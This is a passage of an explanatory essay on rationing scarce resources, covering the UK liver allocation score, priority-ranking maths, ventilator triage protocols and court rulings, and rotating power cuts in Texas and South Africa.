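These are modelled scores based largely on one unit's patients, and they do not show how many younger people missed a transplant as a result. If older patients do die sooner on the waiting list, a system meant to prevent deaths should favour them to some degree, and Attia and colleagues note that death rates evened out across ages after the scheme began. But the scheme's stated aim also included years of life, and a five-year window leaves out most of the years that a 30-year-old could gain.

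In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group objected that the cap underestimated the gain for younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues quote this objection and the developers' explanation that five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. That reason is weaker now, because by 2021, patients who received livers in 2006 could be followed for 15 years. It should therefore be possible to estimate survival after a transplant, where most of the uncounted years lie, over a longer period. Long survival without a transplant would remain hard to predict.

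Before an allocator uses a score like this, its designers should publish the ranking under several windows. If the order changes much, the choice of window is a decision about whom to favour, and the designers need to justify that decision.

### Implausible predictions

In 2023 Attia and several of the same colleagues reported that M1 predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it (recounted in Narayanan and colleagues). In the scheme's first three years, excluding the pandemic pause, cancer patients rarely got a liver through the score, although they made up about a fifth of the adults joining the ordinary list. Hospitals could still give cancer patients livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because the national score does not cover those.

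The fault was hard to see in the formula because M1 is two models, one for patients with cancer and one for everyone else, and each can look reasonable alone. The fault shows up only when someone runs the same patient through both.

The tables that NHS Blood and Transplant published suggest one reason cancer patients moved down the list. Risk on the list varied with the year of registration, and the original models treated each new patient as if they had registered in the first year of the data. For patients without cancer, this was 2006, the year with the highest risk. Their estimated risk in later years was between 0.21 and 0.80 times as high. For cancer patients, the first year was 2009. Compared with that year, their estimated risk was about twice as high in 2010, 2.6 times as high in 2011 and 0.7 times as high in 2012. The default therefore overstated the risk for patients without cancer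 and understated it for cancer patients relative to 2010 and 2011. The yearly estimates are imprecise and there may be other causes, but the default probably contributed, even though nobody thought of it as a priority rule.

The updated models, which went live in October 2022, use the most recent group of years as the baseline. Among patients without cancer, the updated M1 estimated the risk for people in hospital at about half (0.54 times) that of otherwise similar people at home. This would lower a patient's score just when they became ill enough to be admitted, which is presumably why the monitoring committee had the factor set to zero the following May.

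Narayanan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care. Low risk on a waiting list could likewise reflect extra care that patients received because doctors knew they were in danger. A simple test would catch many such errors before launch. Developers would change one fact at a time in a set of realistic patient cases and ask clinicians whether the score moves in the right direction.

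Some clinicians defended the score in two replies in *The Lancet*, which are summarised in a reader's comment beneath the article by Narayanan and colleagues. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. Qu and Schmelzle noted that MELD, the need-based score that the critics preferred, also has problems with cancer patients.

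The disputed comparison already held liver function constant, so stable livers cannot explain its result, though they would explain why cancer patients as a group survive longer on the waiting list. The risk of recurrence is a good reason to predict less benefit from a transplant and belongs in M2, the estimate of survival after transplant, but it does not make waiting with a tumour any safer.

### Did fewer people die waiting?

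Raj and colleagues also argued that the score had reduced deaths on the list, and data supported this claim. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), reported on the scheme's first two years, when 68% of the livers it covered were offered by benefit score. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly from the period before, and survival after transplant did not get worse. Patients also lived longer from the day they joined the list, which is the fairest single measure because it includes both those who got a liver and those who did not.

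Later results are less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Within two years of joining, the figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after it. The pandemic disrupted several of the later years, so the worse figures may have little to do with the score.

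It is also hard to know how much of the early improvement came from the score. The UK began ranking by benefit on the same day that it began sharing these livers nationally, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement came from national sharing or simply from a better measure of need. Allen and colleagues found that the combined score did better than M1 or M2 alone in simulations on patients whose data had not been used to build the models. This is useful evidence, though the life-years in such a simulation are partly predictions from the same kind of model. The scheme as a whole probably prevented some deaths, but nobody seems to have shown that it needed to disadvantage younger patients to do so.

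### What the UK has changed

The 2022 update was meant partly to help cancer patients, and it kept the five-year window. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a group of charities was still asking whether the update had worked.

The official review's draft of September 2025 went further, according to PSC Support. It recommended a need-based score that counted quality of life as well as the risk of death, and it advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with cancer and less common conditions would join the same system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses, and a public calculator would let anyone work out a score. The charity also complained that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier were still missing from the live system. In July 2026, Mehew and colleagues still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in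 use.

A need-based score would stop ranking younger patients below older patients who are equally ill. It would not give younger patients priority for the decades they could gain, which would be a larger change and harder to explain. Adopting it would mean no longer trying to allocate each liver to the patient who would gain the most years of life, but the present score does little to achieve that.

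The United States allocates lungs with a score that makes such choices easier to see. The Composite Allocation Score, in use since March 2023, has a maximum of 100 points. Up to 25 points depend on the patient's risk of dying within a year without a transplant, and up to 25 on expected survival over the five years after one. Patients can get up to 15 points if their blood type, height or immune sensitivity makes a match harder to find. Patients who were under 18 when they joined the list get 20, people who have donated an organ get 5, and up to 10 depend on how easily the lungs can reach the hospital. Half of the total still depends on statistical predictions over fixed periods, so this score can go wrong in some of the same ways. But the priority for children is a published number that people can debate, whereas the liver score's preference for older patients came from regression weights,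 and outsiders had to simulate patients to measure it.

### Strict ranking and weighted shares

A priority score, whether it comes from a regression or a sum of points, usually determines a strict ranking, and the next unit goes to the highest-ranked person left. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares this with weighted shares, in which every group gets a set portion of the supply. The UK liver scheme uses both methods, with a separate list for less common conditions.

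Suppose there are B units and several groups, with nᵢ people in group i. Under strict ranking, let Aᵢ be the number of people in all the groups ranked above group i. If the units run out partway through a group, everyone in it has the same chance. A person's chance of getting a unit is then:

Pᵢ = (B − Aᵢ) / nᵢ, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

Under weighted shares, group i has a weight wᵢ, and the chance is:

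Pᵢ = wᵢB / (nᵢ × sum of all weights), with a maximum of 1

Suppose three groups of 20, 30 and 50 people have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and 35 units are available. Strict ranking serves all 20 people in the first group, leaves 15 units for the 30 people in the second, and leaves none for the third. Weighted shares give the first group half of the units, or 17.5 for 20 people, so each person in that group has a chance of about 0.88 of receiving one. The table also shows the results for a supply of 15 units.

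| Rule and supply | Group of 20 | Group of 30 | Group of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 35 units | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weighted, 35 units | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Strict, 15 units | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted, 15 units | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Under weighted shares, cutting the supply from 35 units to 15 reduces everyone's chance by the same proportion. The absolute gap between the first and third groups shrinks from 0.76 to 0.33, but the ratio stays at 7.5 to 1. Under strict ranking, the same cut takes the second group from half the first group's chance to none. The absolute gap between the first and third groups still falls from 1 to 0.75, so an official who looked only at that gap would report that inequality had fallen.

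Because groups overlap, a rule that ranks people by one characteristic can also separate them by another. Moon and Guha illustrate this with shelter data from a large North American city. If families come before single adults and only 5% of people get housing, refugees have a 5.5% chance and non-refugees 4.4%, because more of the refugees are in families. A policymaker sees a gap of about one percentage point, while someone in the shelter sees that refugees are 26% more likely to be housed. Weighted shares of 70% for families and 30% for single adults, which Moon and Guha chose arbitrarily, cut that advantage to 13%.

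Moon and Guha think the ratio may be closer to how people experience the system, but it can also mislead. In another of their examples, one group has a 40% chance and the other 1%. Adding one percentage point to each group's chance cuts the ratio from 40 to about 20, but the difference stays at 39 points, and neither group has gained on the other in the number of people served. An allocator should report both figures and each group's actual chance, and should recalculate them for a smaller supply before any cut happens.

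Weighted shares have a drawback that doesn't appear in either figure. With 15 units, strict ranking gives all 15 to the first group, while weighted shares give it 7.5 and divide the rest among the other groups. If people in the first group will die without a unit and the others can wait, the more equal rule leads to seven or eight more deaths. If the order of the groups reflects a rough guess about need, the harm is much smaller.

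The formulas cover a single round with fixed weights. They also leave a group's surplus unused. With 60 units, the first group's share would be 30 units for 20 people, and 10 units would go to waste while 50 people elsewhere had none. Moon and Guha made this assumption to keep the arithmetic simple. A real allocator should pass the surplus on, and its rules need to state who gets it.

### Accuracy and the price of fairness

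Strict ranking treats the scores as accurate, so it matters how accurate they are. Moon and colleagues, whose law relates disparity to scarcity and accuracy, argue that inaccurate scores have one unintended benefit, because their errors work a little like a lottery and give some people in the lower-scoring group a chance that accurate scores would take away.

In the simulation, two groups' average needs differ by half a standard deviation, and 5% of people get the resource. With a perfectly accurate score (ρ = 1), 7.4% of the first group and 2.6% of the second get it, a ratio of about 2.8. By the same formulas, halving ρ to 0.5 lowers the ratio to about 1.7. But it also roughly halves the difference between recipients' average need and the overall average, so much of the resource goes to people who need it less.

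In the American cancer data, the wider ratio may reflect a real difference in need. A machine-learning model predicted an average five-year risk of death of 42% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. When only the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk were chosen, they included 8.8% of the Black patients and 4.5% of the White patients. If treatment helps those at highest risk, blurring the score would shift treatment away from the group in greater danger.

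The mathematical law holds for two bell curves of equal width, and it becomes exact only as the resource gets extremely scarce. In the tests on real data, Moon and colleagues added random noise to an existing score rather than comparing better and worse models. This shows that adding noise narrows the gap, but not that a more accurate score would widen it. The Canadian test covered 583 families, scored by a language model from their case notes, so few ranked at the very top and the results were unsteady. The remedy Moon and colleagues suggest, broad priority bands with a lottery inside each, is most attractive where small differences in score mean little.

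Bachmat and Livni Navon ask how much total benefit an allocator gives up when it divides resources more evenly between groups. They define the price of fairness as the number of people who would benefit under the most efficient allocation, divided by the number who would benefit under the fairest one. For example, an allocator might have 100 units to divide between two groups of equal size. In group A, the model can identify 100 people who each have an 80% chance of benefiting. The model has so little information about group B that it estimates a 5% chance for everyone there. The most efficient allocation sends every unit to group A, and 80 people benefit.

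Max-min fairness does as much as possible for whichever group is worse off. Here it would equalise the number who benefit in each group by giving 94 units to group B and 6 to group A. Fewer than 10 people would benefit in total, and the largest possible total is about 8.5 times as high. If the chance in group B were 1%, only two people would benefit and the ratio would be about 40. The ratio has no upper limit, because the less information the model has about a group, the more units that group needs to match the other. Equal opportunity, a common fairness test that gives people who would benefit the same chance of receiving a unit in every group, leads to the same result when the groups have equal shares of such people.

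Proportional fairness avoids this by maximising the product of the two groups' benefits. In the example, it gives each group 50 units, and between 42 and 43 people benefit. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that with two groups of equal size and accurate probabilities, this rule achieves at least half of the greatest possible benefit. They also propose a version of equal opportunity that compares each group's result with the best it could have achieved with all the units. With m groups, it guarantees at least 1/m of the maximum, which is half for two groups but only a tenth for ten.

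A guarantee of half is weak when the resource is a liver, and the proofs treat every success as equally valuable. They also take the model's information as given. The 5% figure for group B may mean that few people there would benefit, or that the clinics serving them keep poor records. If the records are the problem, improving them would help group B without reducing group A's benefit per unit, and an allocator should look into this before choosing a rule for dividing the 100 units.

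## Ventilator triage in an emergency

The liver score is in daily use, and statisticians have had years to debate it. Hospitals use a ventilator protocol only when they run out of machines, and staff must then apply it within hours to patients who will probably die without a ventilator. Most American protocols rank patients by a fixed points score that a doctor could work out on paper. Two influential protocols show how such rules work and how much they can differ. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law wrote its *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) for a severe flu pandemic. The University of Pittsburgh published *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020) in the first weeks of COVID-19 and revised it a year later.

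### From shortage to score

Before triage can start, someone has to decide that normal care is no longer possible. Under the University of Pittsburgh's 2020 version, a hospital could start triage only if its intensive care was full or about to be and a regional authority had declared an emergency. The 2021 revision, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency*, no longer required the declaration, but it required the hospital to have tried and failed to transfer patients elsewhere. New York's guidelines are voluntary, but the task force wanted every hospital in the state to adopt them together so that access to ventilators would not vary widely between hospitals.

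A triage officer or committee, not the treating doctor, decides who gets a ventilator. In New York, the doctor examines the patient and sends the results to the officer or committee, who has no direct contact with the patient. Pittsburgh also appoints a separate triage officer, with a nurse and an administrator to help if the hospital can spare them. The separation is meant to make decisions consistent and keep doctors from having to choose between their own patients. But an officer who works only from data will miss whatever the doctor did not record.

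Both protocols originally relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores the lungs, blood clotting, the liver, blood pressure, the brain and the kidneys from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24. A higher total means a sicker patient.

New York first excludes patients with conditions that kill almost at once, such as a cardiac arrest that does not respond to treatment. It then gives each remaining patient a colour code. Patients with a SOFA score of up to 7, or with only one failing organ, are coded red and come first. Those with scores of 8 to 11 are yellow, and those with scores above 11 are blue and get a ventilator only if there is one to spare. The triage officer may not compare patients with the same colour code, so a lottery decides between them.

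Pittsburgh's 2020 version converts a patient's SOFA score into 1 to 4 points. It adds 2 points if the patient would probably die within five years even after recovering, or 4 points if within one year. Patients with 1 to 3 points have the highest priority, followed by those with 4 or 5, then those with 6 to 8. Hospital leaders decide at least twice a day how many of these groups they can serve.

The 2021 version removed the five-year criterion. Hospitals could already replace SOFA with another validated score, and the revision suggested LAPS2, citing evidence that SOFA predicted deaths from COVID-19 poorly. The revision also subtracted a point for front-line essential workers and another for people from the most deprived neighbourhoods.

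### Two patients and one ventilator

Suppose patient A has a SOFA score of 10 and no other illness. Patient B has a score of 6 but has a disease that will probably kill her within a year. For the 2021 version, assume A has a 60% risk of dying in hospital and B has a 30% risk. The last row shows the result if B could expect to live three years instead.

| Patient | New York 2015 | Pittsburgh 2020 | Pittsburgh 2021 |
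|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yellow, middle | 3 points, highest | 3 points, highest |
| B, under a year to live | Red, highest | 2 + 4 = 6 points, lowest | 2 + 4 = 6 points, lowest |
| B, three years to live | Red, highest | 2 + 2 = 4 points, middle | 2 points, highest |

New York considers only whether a patient will survive the present illness, so B gets the ventilator. Under both Pittsburgh versions, A gets it. But if B has three years to live, A wins by a point in 2020 and B wins by a point in 2021, although nothing about either patient has changed. (A hospital that used the 2021 version's broad groups instead of raw points would treat them as tied.)

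The gap between protocols can be even wider. *Winning the Lottery*, a simulation with nine invented patients, includes a 45-year-old nurse with a SOFA score of 14 and no other significant illness. New York would put her in blue, its lowest-priority category. Under Pittsburgh's 2021 version, a risk of death above 75% would give her 4 points, but her job would subtract 1, putting her in the highest-priority group. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* found similar disagreement when it applied two protocols to the records of real intensive-care patients, none of whom had COVID-19. One protocol gave the lowest priority to 4.3% of admissions and the other to 8.9%, with substantially different patients in each group.

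New York scores patients again 48 hours and 120 hours after they get a ventilator, and every 48 hours after that. If B's score stays at 6, she drops to yellow at the first check and to blue at the second. If a red or yellow patient is then waiting, the officer takes a ventilator from a blue patient, chosen by lottery if there are several. Patients who are red when reassessed keep their ventilators.

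The Pittsburgh policy sets no fixed timing because it depends on the disease. Patients who improve keep their ventilators, and those who get substantially worse lose them. The policy doesn't say what happens to A if his score stays at 10. In New York, an unchanged score of 10 would move him into the blue category after 48 hours.

Gaps in a triage protocol matter once someone tries to program it. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) shows that New York's protocol can be written as a simple decision tree, with one decision when the patient first needs a ventilator and one at each of the first two checks. But to code the protocol for *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had to fill three gaps, including which colour to assign a patient whose first score was exactly 7.

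### What happened when researchers replayed the rules

Hospitals have rarely used these protocols to refuse anyone a ventilator. Walsh and colleagues cite one case in New York City in the spring of 2020. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 hospitals around Chicago and St. Louis over two years of the pandemic, and none of them activated a protocol or ran out of ventilators. Idaho activated crisis standards statewide in September 2021, but activation permits many kinds of reduced care and does not mean that anyone was denied a ventilator.

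Most of the evidence therefore comes from retrospective simulations. Researchers take the records of patients who all received ventilators, apply a triage protocol as if fewer ventilators had been available, and usually assume that every patient denied one under the protocol would have died.

Walsh and colleagues simulated New York's protocol on 674 patients from one hospital system, starting on the day in 2020 when demand for ventilators passed 95% of the system's pre-pandemic supply. The shortage lasted 15 days and left about 164 patients without a ventilator. About 94% of them were already on one and would have had it withdrawn.

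Of the roughly 154 patients whose ventilators were withdrawn, about 71 had survived in reality, compared with only about 53 of the people who received those ventilators. On the study's assumptions, reallocation would therefore have caused about 18 more deaths than it prevented. The difference in survival rates falls just short of statistical significance, but the results show no sign of the benefit that justifies taking a ventilator from someone.

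The timetable is a likely reason. Under New York's rules, which were written with flu in mind, patients should show clear improvement by day five, but the typical patient in this group spent 12 days on a ventilator. Nearly half of the refused patients had been on a ventilator for at least a week and were moderately ill or not improving. About 61% of that subgroup had survived. The lottery among blue patients made things worse by ignoring large differences in their chances of survival. When Walsh and colleagues split the blue group by current SOFA score, the share of refused patients who had survived fell from 44% to 25%, although about 24 more patients were refused.

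Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, tested only the first decision, using 3,707 admissions in Rochester, New York. With one ventilator for every two patients, New York's protocol saved about 13 more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery, while ranking people by age in ten-year bands saved 29 more. New York's small advantage is unsurprising, because 86% of the patients had SOFA scores in the protocol's top band, which made it mostly a lottery when only half of the patients could have a ventilator.

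Hermsen and colleagues measured prediction directly in 7,660 patients. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen survivor. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. In the ten hospitals kept aside for testing, New York's bands got 0.51 and the full SOFA score 0.54. Adding age raised this to 0.62, which is still modest. Their combined score is:

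0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

A 78-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 gets 19.6, and a 28-year-old with a SOFA score of 10 gets 12.6. SOFA alone would put the older patient first. Among patients under 40, a model based on SOFA predicted that 13% would die, but 5% did. Among those over 80, it predicted that 14% would die, but 31% did.

Missing tests can also make patients look healthier than they are. Software in Rochester could extract SOFA scores from hospital records every 30 minutes, which would save staff much work, but it counted any missing value as normal. Walsh and colleagues also counted missing values as normal. In their data, 31% of the patients who started out red lacked at least three of the six components, and only 20% of those patients survived, about the same as in the blue group. A blank field in the benefit systems could make someone lose their payment, but here it moves a very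 sick patient to the front. A triage program should flag an incomplete score to the officer instead of ranking it alongside complete ones.

The newest replay, *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), sets up a comparison of eight strategies on 2,365 patients. Its survival results are to follow separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Health Care Resources* (2023) tests a machine-learning allocator against SOFA bands, a lottery and a youngest-first rule. A better prediction model would help, but an allocation system would still need a sensible rule for when to take a ventilator away.

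### Differences by race

In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (2021), Miller, Han and colleagues compared 95,549 intensive-care patients and found that Black patients died less often than White patients with the same SOFA score. A protocol that uses the score as a measure of the risk of death will therefore give Black patients too low a priority. Hermsen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their test hospitals, where the SOFA model predicted death in 13.6% of Black patients' episodes on life support and the actual figure was 12.0%. For White patients, it predicted 13.7% and the actual figure was 14.5%. Including age barely changed the prediction for Black patients. One suspected cause is the creatinine blood test used for the score's kidney component.

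It is less clear who would lose a ventilator. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* covers 498 adults whom staff scored during a real surge, in case they had to ration. The share of Black patients placed in the lowest priority group was nearly twice the share of other patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients at Yale's hospitals were more likely than White patients to arrive with a SOFA score of 6 or more, while Hispanic patients were not.

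The replays of New York's protocol were more reassuring. Walsh and colleagues found no sign that it widened racial gaps, though the race of a third of their patients was unknown. In Rochester, every protocol except the lottery gave Black and Hispanic patients slightly or considerably more ventilators than White patients. Black patients there were on average eight years younger than White patients and had lower SOFA scores when ventilation began.

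There is good evidence that the score is biased, but the effect on refusals depends on who falls ill and what else the protocol counts. Pittsburgh tries to correct for the bias by adjusting the scores of patients from deprived neighbourhoods by one point. It does not use race, because the university thought that would meet legal and political barriers. Staff can look up a patient's home address in a deprivation index in less than a minute.

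### Exclusions and disability rights

A categorical exclusion bars everyone with a named condition. These patients are told they are ineligible for a treatment that the same hospital would have given them a month earlier. One Canadian protocol in the 2026 comparison by Walsh and colleagues excludes people with advanced heart failure and people aged 80 or over with a certain level of frailty.

Disability-rights advocates object that a diagnosis is a poor predictor of whether a particular person will survive, and that lists of excluded diagnoses invite doctors to judge whose life is worth saving. Pittsburgh rejected exclusions for similar reasons. It also considered them too rigid for a shortage that may ease within days, and unnecessary when a hospital can give everyone a score and set the cutoff according to supply.

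New York's list is much narrower, but in April the NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group, argued that the guidelines would still disproportionately disqualify disabled people, because underlying conditions can worsen symptoms and slow recovery. It said this violated two federal laws, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. New York's 48-hour and 120-hour checks do penalise slow recovery. People who use a ventilator at home face a further risk, because they fall under the protocol like everyone else if they go to a New York hospital for treatment. Pittsburgh's 2021 version, by contrast, forbids hospitals to take a patient's own long-term ventilator for someone else.

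Federal civil-rights complaints changed state plans. In April 2020 Alabama agreed to drop a 2010 plan that described people with severe intellectual disabilities as possibly poor candidates for ventilators. Hermsen and colleagues report that many states also removed age from their protocols after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. Hermsen and colleagues think this was a mistake, and their data support the view that including age makes predictions more accurate. New York's task force had already decided that greater accuracy doesn't justify refusing older people more often, although a child may get the ventilator when tied with an adult.

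Abolishing exclusions may also change less than it seems. Under Pittsburgh's 2020 points, patients with less than a year to live score at least 5, so they are always refused when only the top-priority group gets ventilators. They are reconsidered as soon as supply improves, but New York also reassesses its excluded patients if ventilators become available. Abolishing exclusions makes the most difference when the list is long, like the Canadian one, and when staff treat it as final.

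Exclusions can also be hard to apply consistently. Walsh and colleagues could not write code for New York's catch-all exclusion covering any other almost immediately fatal condition, or for a University of California rule about cancer patients expected to live a year or less. In a real emergency, individual doctors would have to interpret these rules.

### Taking back a ventilator

Most refusals in the New York replay meant removing a machine that was keeping someone alive, whereas a patient who is refused a liver never had it. Pittsburgh defends removal on the grounds that otherwise the people who happened to fall ill first would keep the ventilators, however poor their chances. New York wants staff to tell patients and families at the start that the ventilator is a trial and may have to be removed.

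Triage teams also have very little time to correct a mistake. Pittsburgh aims to finish the first assessment within 90 minutes. A family can challenge an initial refusal only by claiming an error in the score or the tie-break, and the team responds by redoing the calculation. A withdrawal gets a fuller review by at least three people outside the triage team, by telephone if necessary, but they must finish before the delay harms waiting patients. New York limits urgent appeals to procedural errors. It also reviews all cases afterwards, which can improve later decisions but is too late to help patients who have died.

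Germany went further and banned withdrawal for a time. On 16 December 2021 its Constitutional Court held that the legislature had failed in its duty to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage. The court told it to act without delay, according to CBP's *Stellungnahme an das Bundesverfassungsgericht* (2024), a submission from a Catholic association of disability services. The legislature responded with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which CBP dates to 14 December 2022. The section allowed doctors to choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival, and it barred them from reallocating treatment capacity that a patient already had, so New York's reassessments would have been illegal under it.

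Doctors, including two emergency and intensive-care specialists from Bremerhaven, challenged the law, according to the regional medical chamber's statement, Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). The court declared section 5c void in a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. The operative part appears in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the court based its decision on doctors' freedom to practise their occupation under Article 12 of the constitution.

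The law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) explains that the constitution may in principle permit rules that limit doctors' freedom, but that the federal government had no power to make these particular ones. The ruling therefore does not approve withdrawal or give doctors a right to decide as they like, and the duty the court set out in 2021 presumably now falls to the states. The medical chamber in Bremen welcomed the decision. The German Disability Council's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) warned that disabled people again feared discrimination in a crisis, and that the rules might come to depend on where a patient lives.

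## Rotating power cuts and lotteries

A system that ranks people refuses the same ones for as long as their scores stay low. Rotation and lotteries, which are older methods, spread refusals more widely. Rotation means everyone takes a turn going without, while a lottery gives everyone some chance of being served. Grid operators rotate power cuts when electricity is short, and some American hospitals drew lots for scarce COVID-19 drugs. Neither method needs machine learning, although some researchers want to build lotteries into systems that use it.

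### How an operator cuts power

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. American grids run at 60 hertz, and this frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse and can shut down the whole grid. To prevent this, operators cut off some customers, which is called load-shedding.

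*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a federal inquiry by FERC and NERC, explains how rotating power cuts work in Texas. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, first calls on its reserves and on customers who have agreed to reduce their demand. If that is not enough, it orders the utilities to cut a set number of megawatts. The utilities switch off some feeders, the lines that carry power to a neighbourhood or a group of streets, and after a while restore them and switch off others.

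Utilities leave some feeders on because those feeders supply critical loads, such as hospitals, police and fire stations, waterworks and homes with life-sustaining equipment. The exemption covers the whole feeder, so a household that happens to share one with a hospital also keeps its power.

Automatic relays are the last defence when the frequency drops too fast for people to react. In Texas they must disconnect at least 5% of the load at 59.3 hertz, 15% at 58.9 and 25% at 58.5, typically within half a second. A feeder that is already off has no load left to shed, so utilities try to keep feeders with these relays out of the rotation, which in effect makes them a second exempt group.

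### The arithmetic of taking turns

If feeders carry similar loads and take equal turns, the share of time that each one spends off is:

share of time off = C / (L − E)

When power cuts rotate evenly, the share of time each non-exempt feeder is off equals the megawatts to be cut divided by the total demand on non-exempt feeders. If a utility must cut 2,000 of 10,000 megawatts and exempts no feeders, each one is off 20% of the time, or 4.8 hours a day. If feeders carrying half the demand are exempt, the rest are off 40% of the time, or 9.6 hours a day.

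| Cut from 10,000 MW | Hours off per day, nothing exempt | Hours off per day, half exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 2,000 MW | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 4,000 MW | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| 5,000 MW | 12 | 24 |

In the bottom right cell, rotation has stopped because every feeder that can be switched off is off all day, and none is left to take its place.

Each exemption therefore means longer outages for other customers. With a cut of 2,000 megawatts and half the load exempt, adding another 500 megawatts to the critical list increases everyone else's outage from 9.6 hours a day to about 10.7. An operator should calculate this increase before agreeing to a new exemption, because each request looks reasonable on its own.

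### Texas in February 2021

An Arctic front hit Texas in mid-February 2021. Power stations and gas wells froze while demand for heating set a winter record, and shortly after midnight on 15 February generators were failing faster than the grid operator, ERCOT, could respond. ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 megawatts of cuts at 1:20 a.m. By 1:51 the grid's frequency was below 59.4 hertz, and generators may disconnect after nine minutes below that level. If the frequency had stayed there that long, the grid would have lost about another 17,000 megawatts of generation and might have shut down completely. ERCOT ordered larger cuts, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after four minutes and 23 seconds. The cuts reached 10,500 megawatts by about 2 a.m. and 20,000 that evening.

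More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Storm damage caused some of the outages, but the ordered cuts lasted nearly three days, and many did not rotate as planned.

The utilities had designed their rotations for much smaller cuts. At the peak they had to shed about 28% of the load while protecting critical feeders and keeping at least 25% of the load in reserve for the relays. Taking two hypothetical shares for the critical feeders, if they carried another 25%, the remaining half would have been off 56% of the time, or more than 13 hours a day. If they carried 40%, the remaining 35% would have been off 80% of the time, or about 19 hours a day. In practice, utilities also had to switch off some of the relay feeders, which left less protection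 against a sudden collapse.

The critical list also omitted most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed. A gas company had to ask its utility for critical status, and the state's application form had excluded "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. ERCOT ordered how many megawatts to cut but did not choose which feeders to cut, and it did not foresee that the cuts would hit sites that supplied fuel to power stations.

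The cuts caused only part of the gas shortage. Sixty percent of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems had them before ERCOT cut anyone off. Loss of power accounted for a little over a fifth of the fall in gas production, and the storm itself caused an unknown share of those power losses. Even so, a better list would have prevented the error of switching off gas plants to save electricity.

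A Texas law passed in June 2021 required a map of the electricity supply chain that officials could use to identify the sites power stations depend on. This is a better way to build a list of critical sites than waiting for applications. The law also limits critical status to gas facilities prepared to run in a weather emergency. That condition is sensible, since exempting a facility that freezes anyway does it no good and exposes other customers to more power cuts. Utilities must now hold at least one load-shedding drill each summer and each winter.

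### South Africa's published stages

South Africa's state utility, Eskom, ran its rotating power cuts to public timetables. It announced the cuts in stages from 1 to 8, with each stage adding about 1,000 megawatts. Under the usual timetable, an area had three two-hour cuts in four days at Stage 1, six at Stage 2 and twelve at Stage 4. At Stage 4 an area was therefore without power for a quarter of the time. The 4,000 megawatts cut at that stage was only about an eighth of national demand, so roughly half of that demand must have been outside the rotation.

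Eskom and the municipalities published the hours of the cuts for each area at each stage. A household that knew its area and the current stage could look up when its power would go off and when it should return, and could plan its cooking or charge a phone beforehand. It could also check whether its area was being cut more often than the timetable allowed. However, the stage could change at short notice, and cuts of the same length can cause some people more hardship than others. A family with solar panels and a battery may barely notice a cut that spoils a shopkeeper's stock.

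### Cutting data centres first

An operator can start by cutting power to very large users instead of rotating cuts among households. Texas moved in this direction with Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains that non-critical customers who take power directly from the high-voltage grid and connected after 31 December 2025 are subject to curtailment in any mandatory load-shedding. The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* requires any equipment needed to cut them off to be in place before they connect.

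The Texas Legislature also provides that ERCOT "may" have a large customer switch to its own backup generators or reduce its demand once ERCOT has used the market services available to it, apart from those that stabilise the frequency. ERCOT can therefore turn to data centres before it rotates power cuts among households, but this wording does not oblige it to. Utility Dive reports that there is also a voluntary programme in which users of 75 megawatts or more can reduce demand on request.

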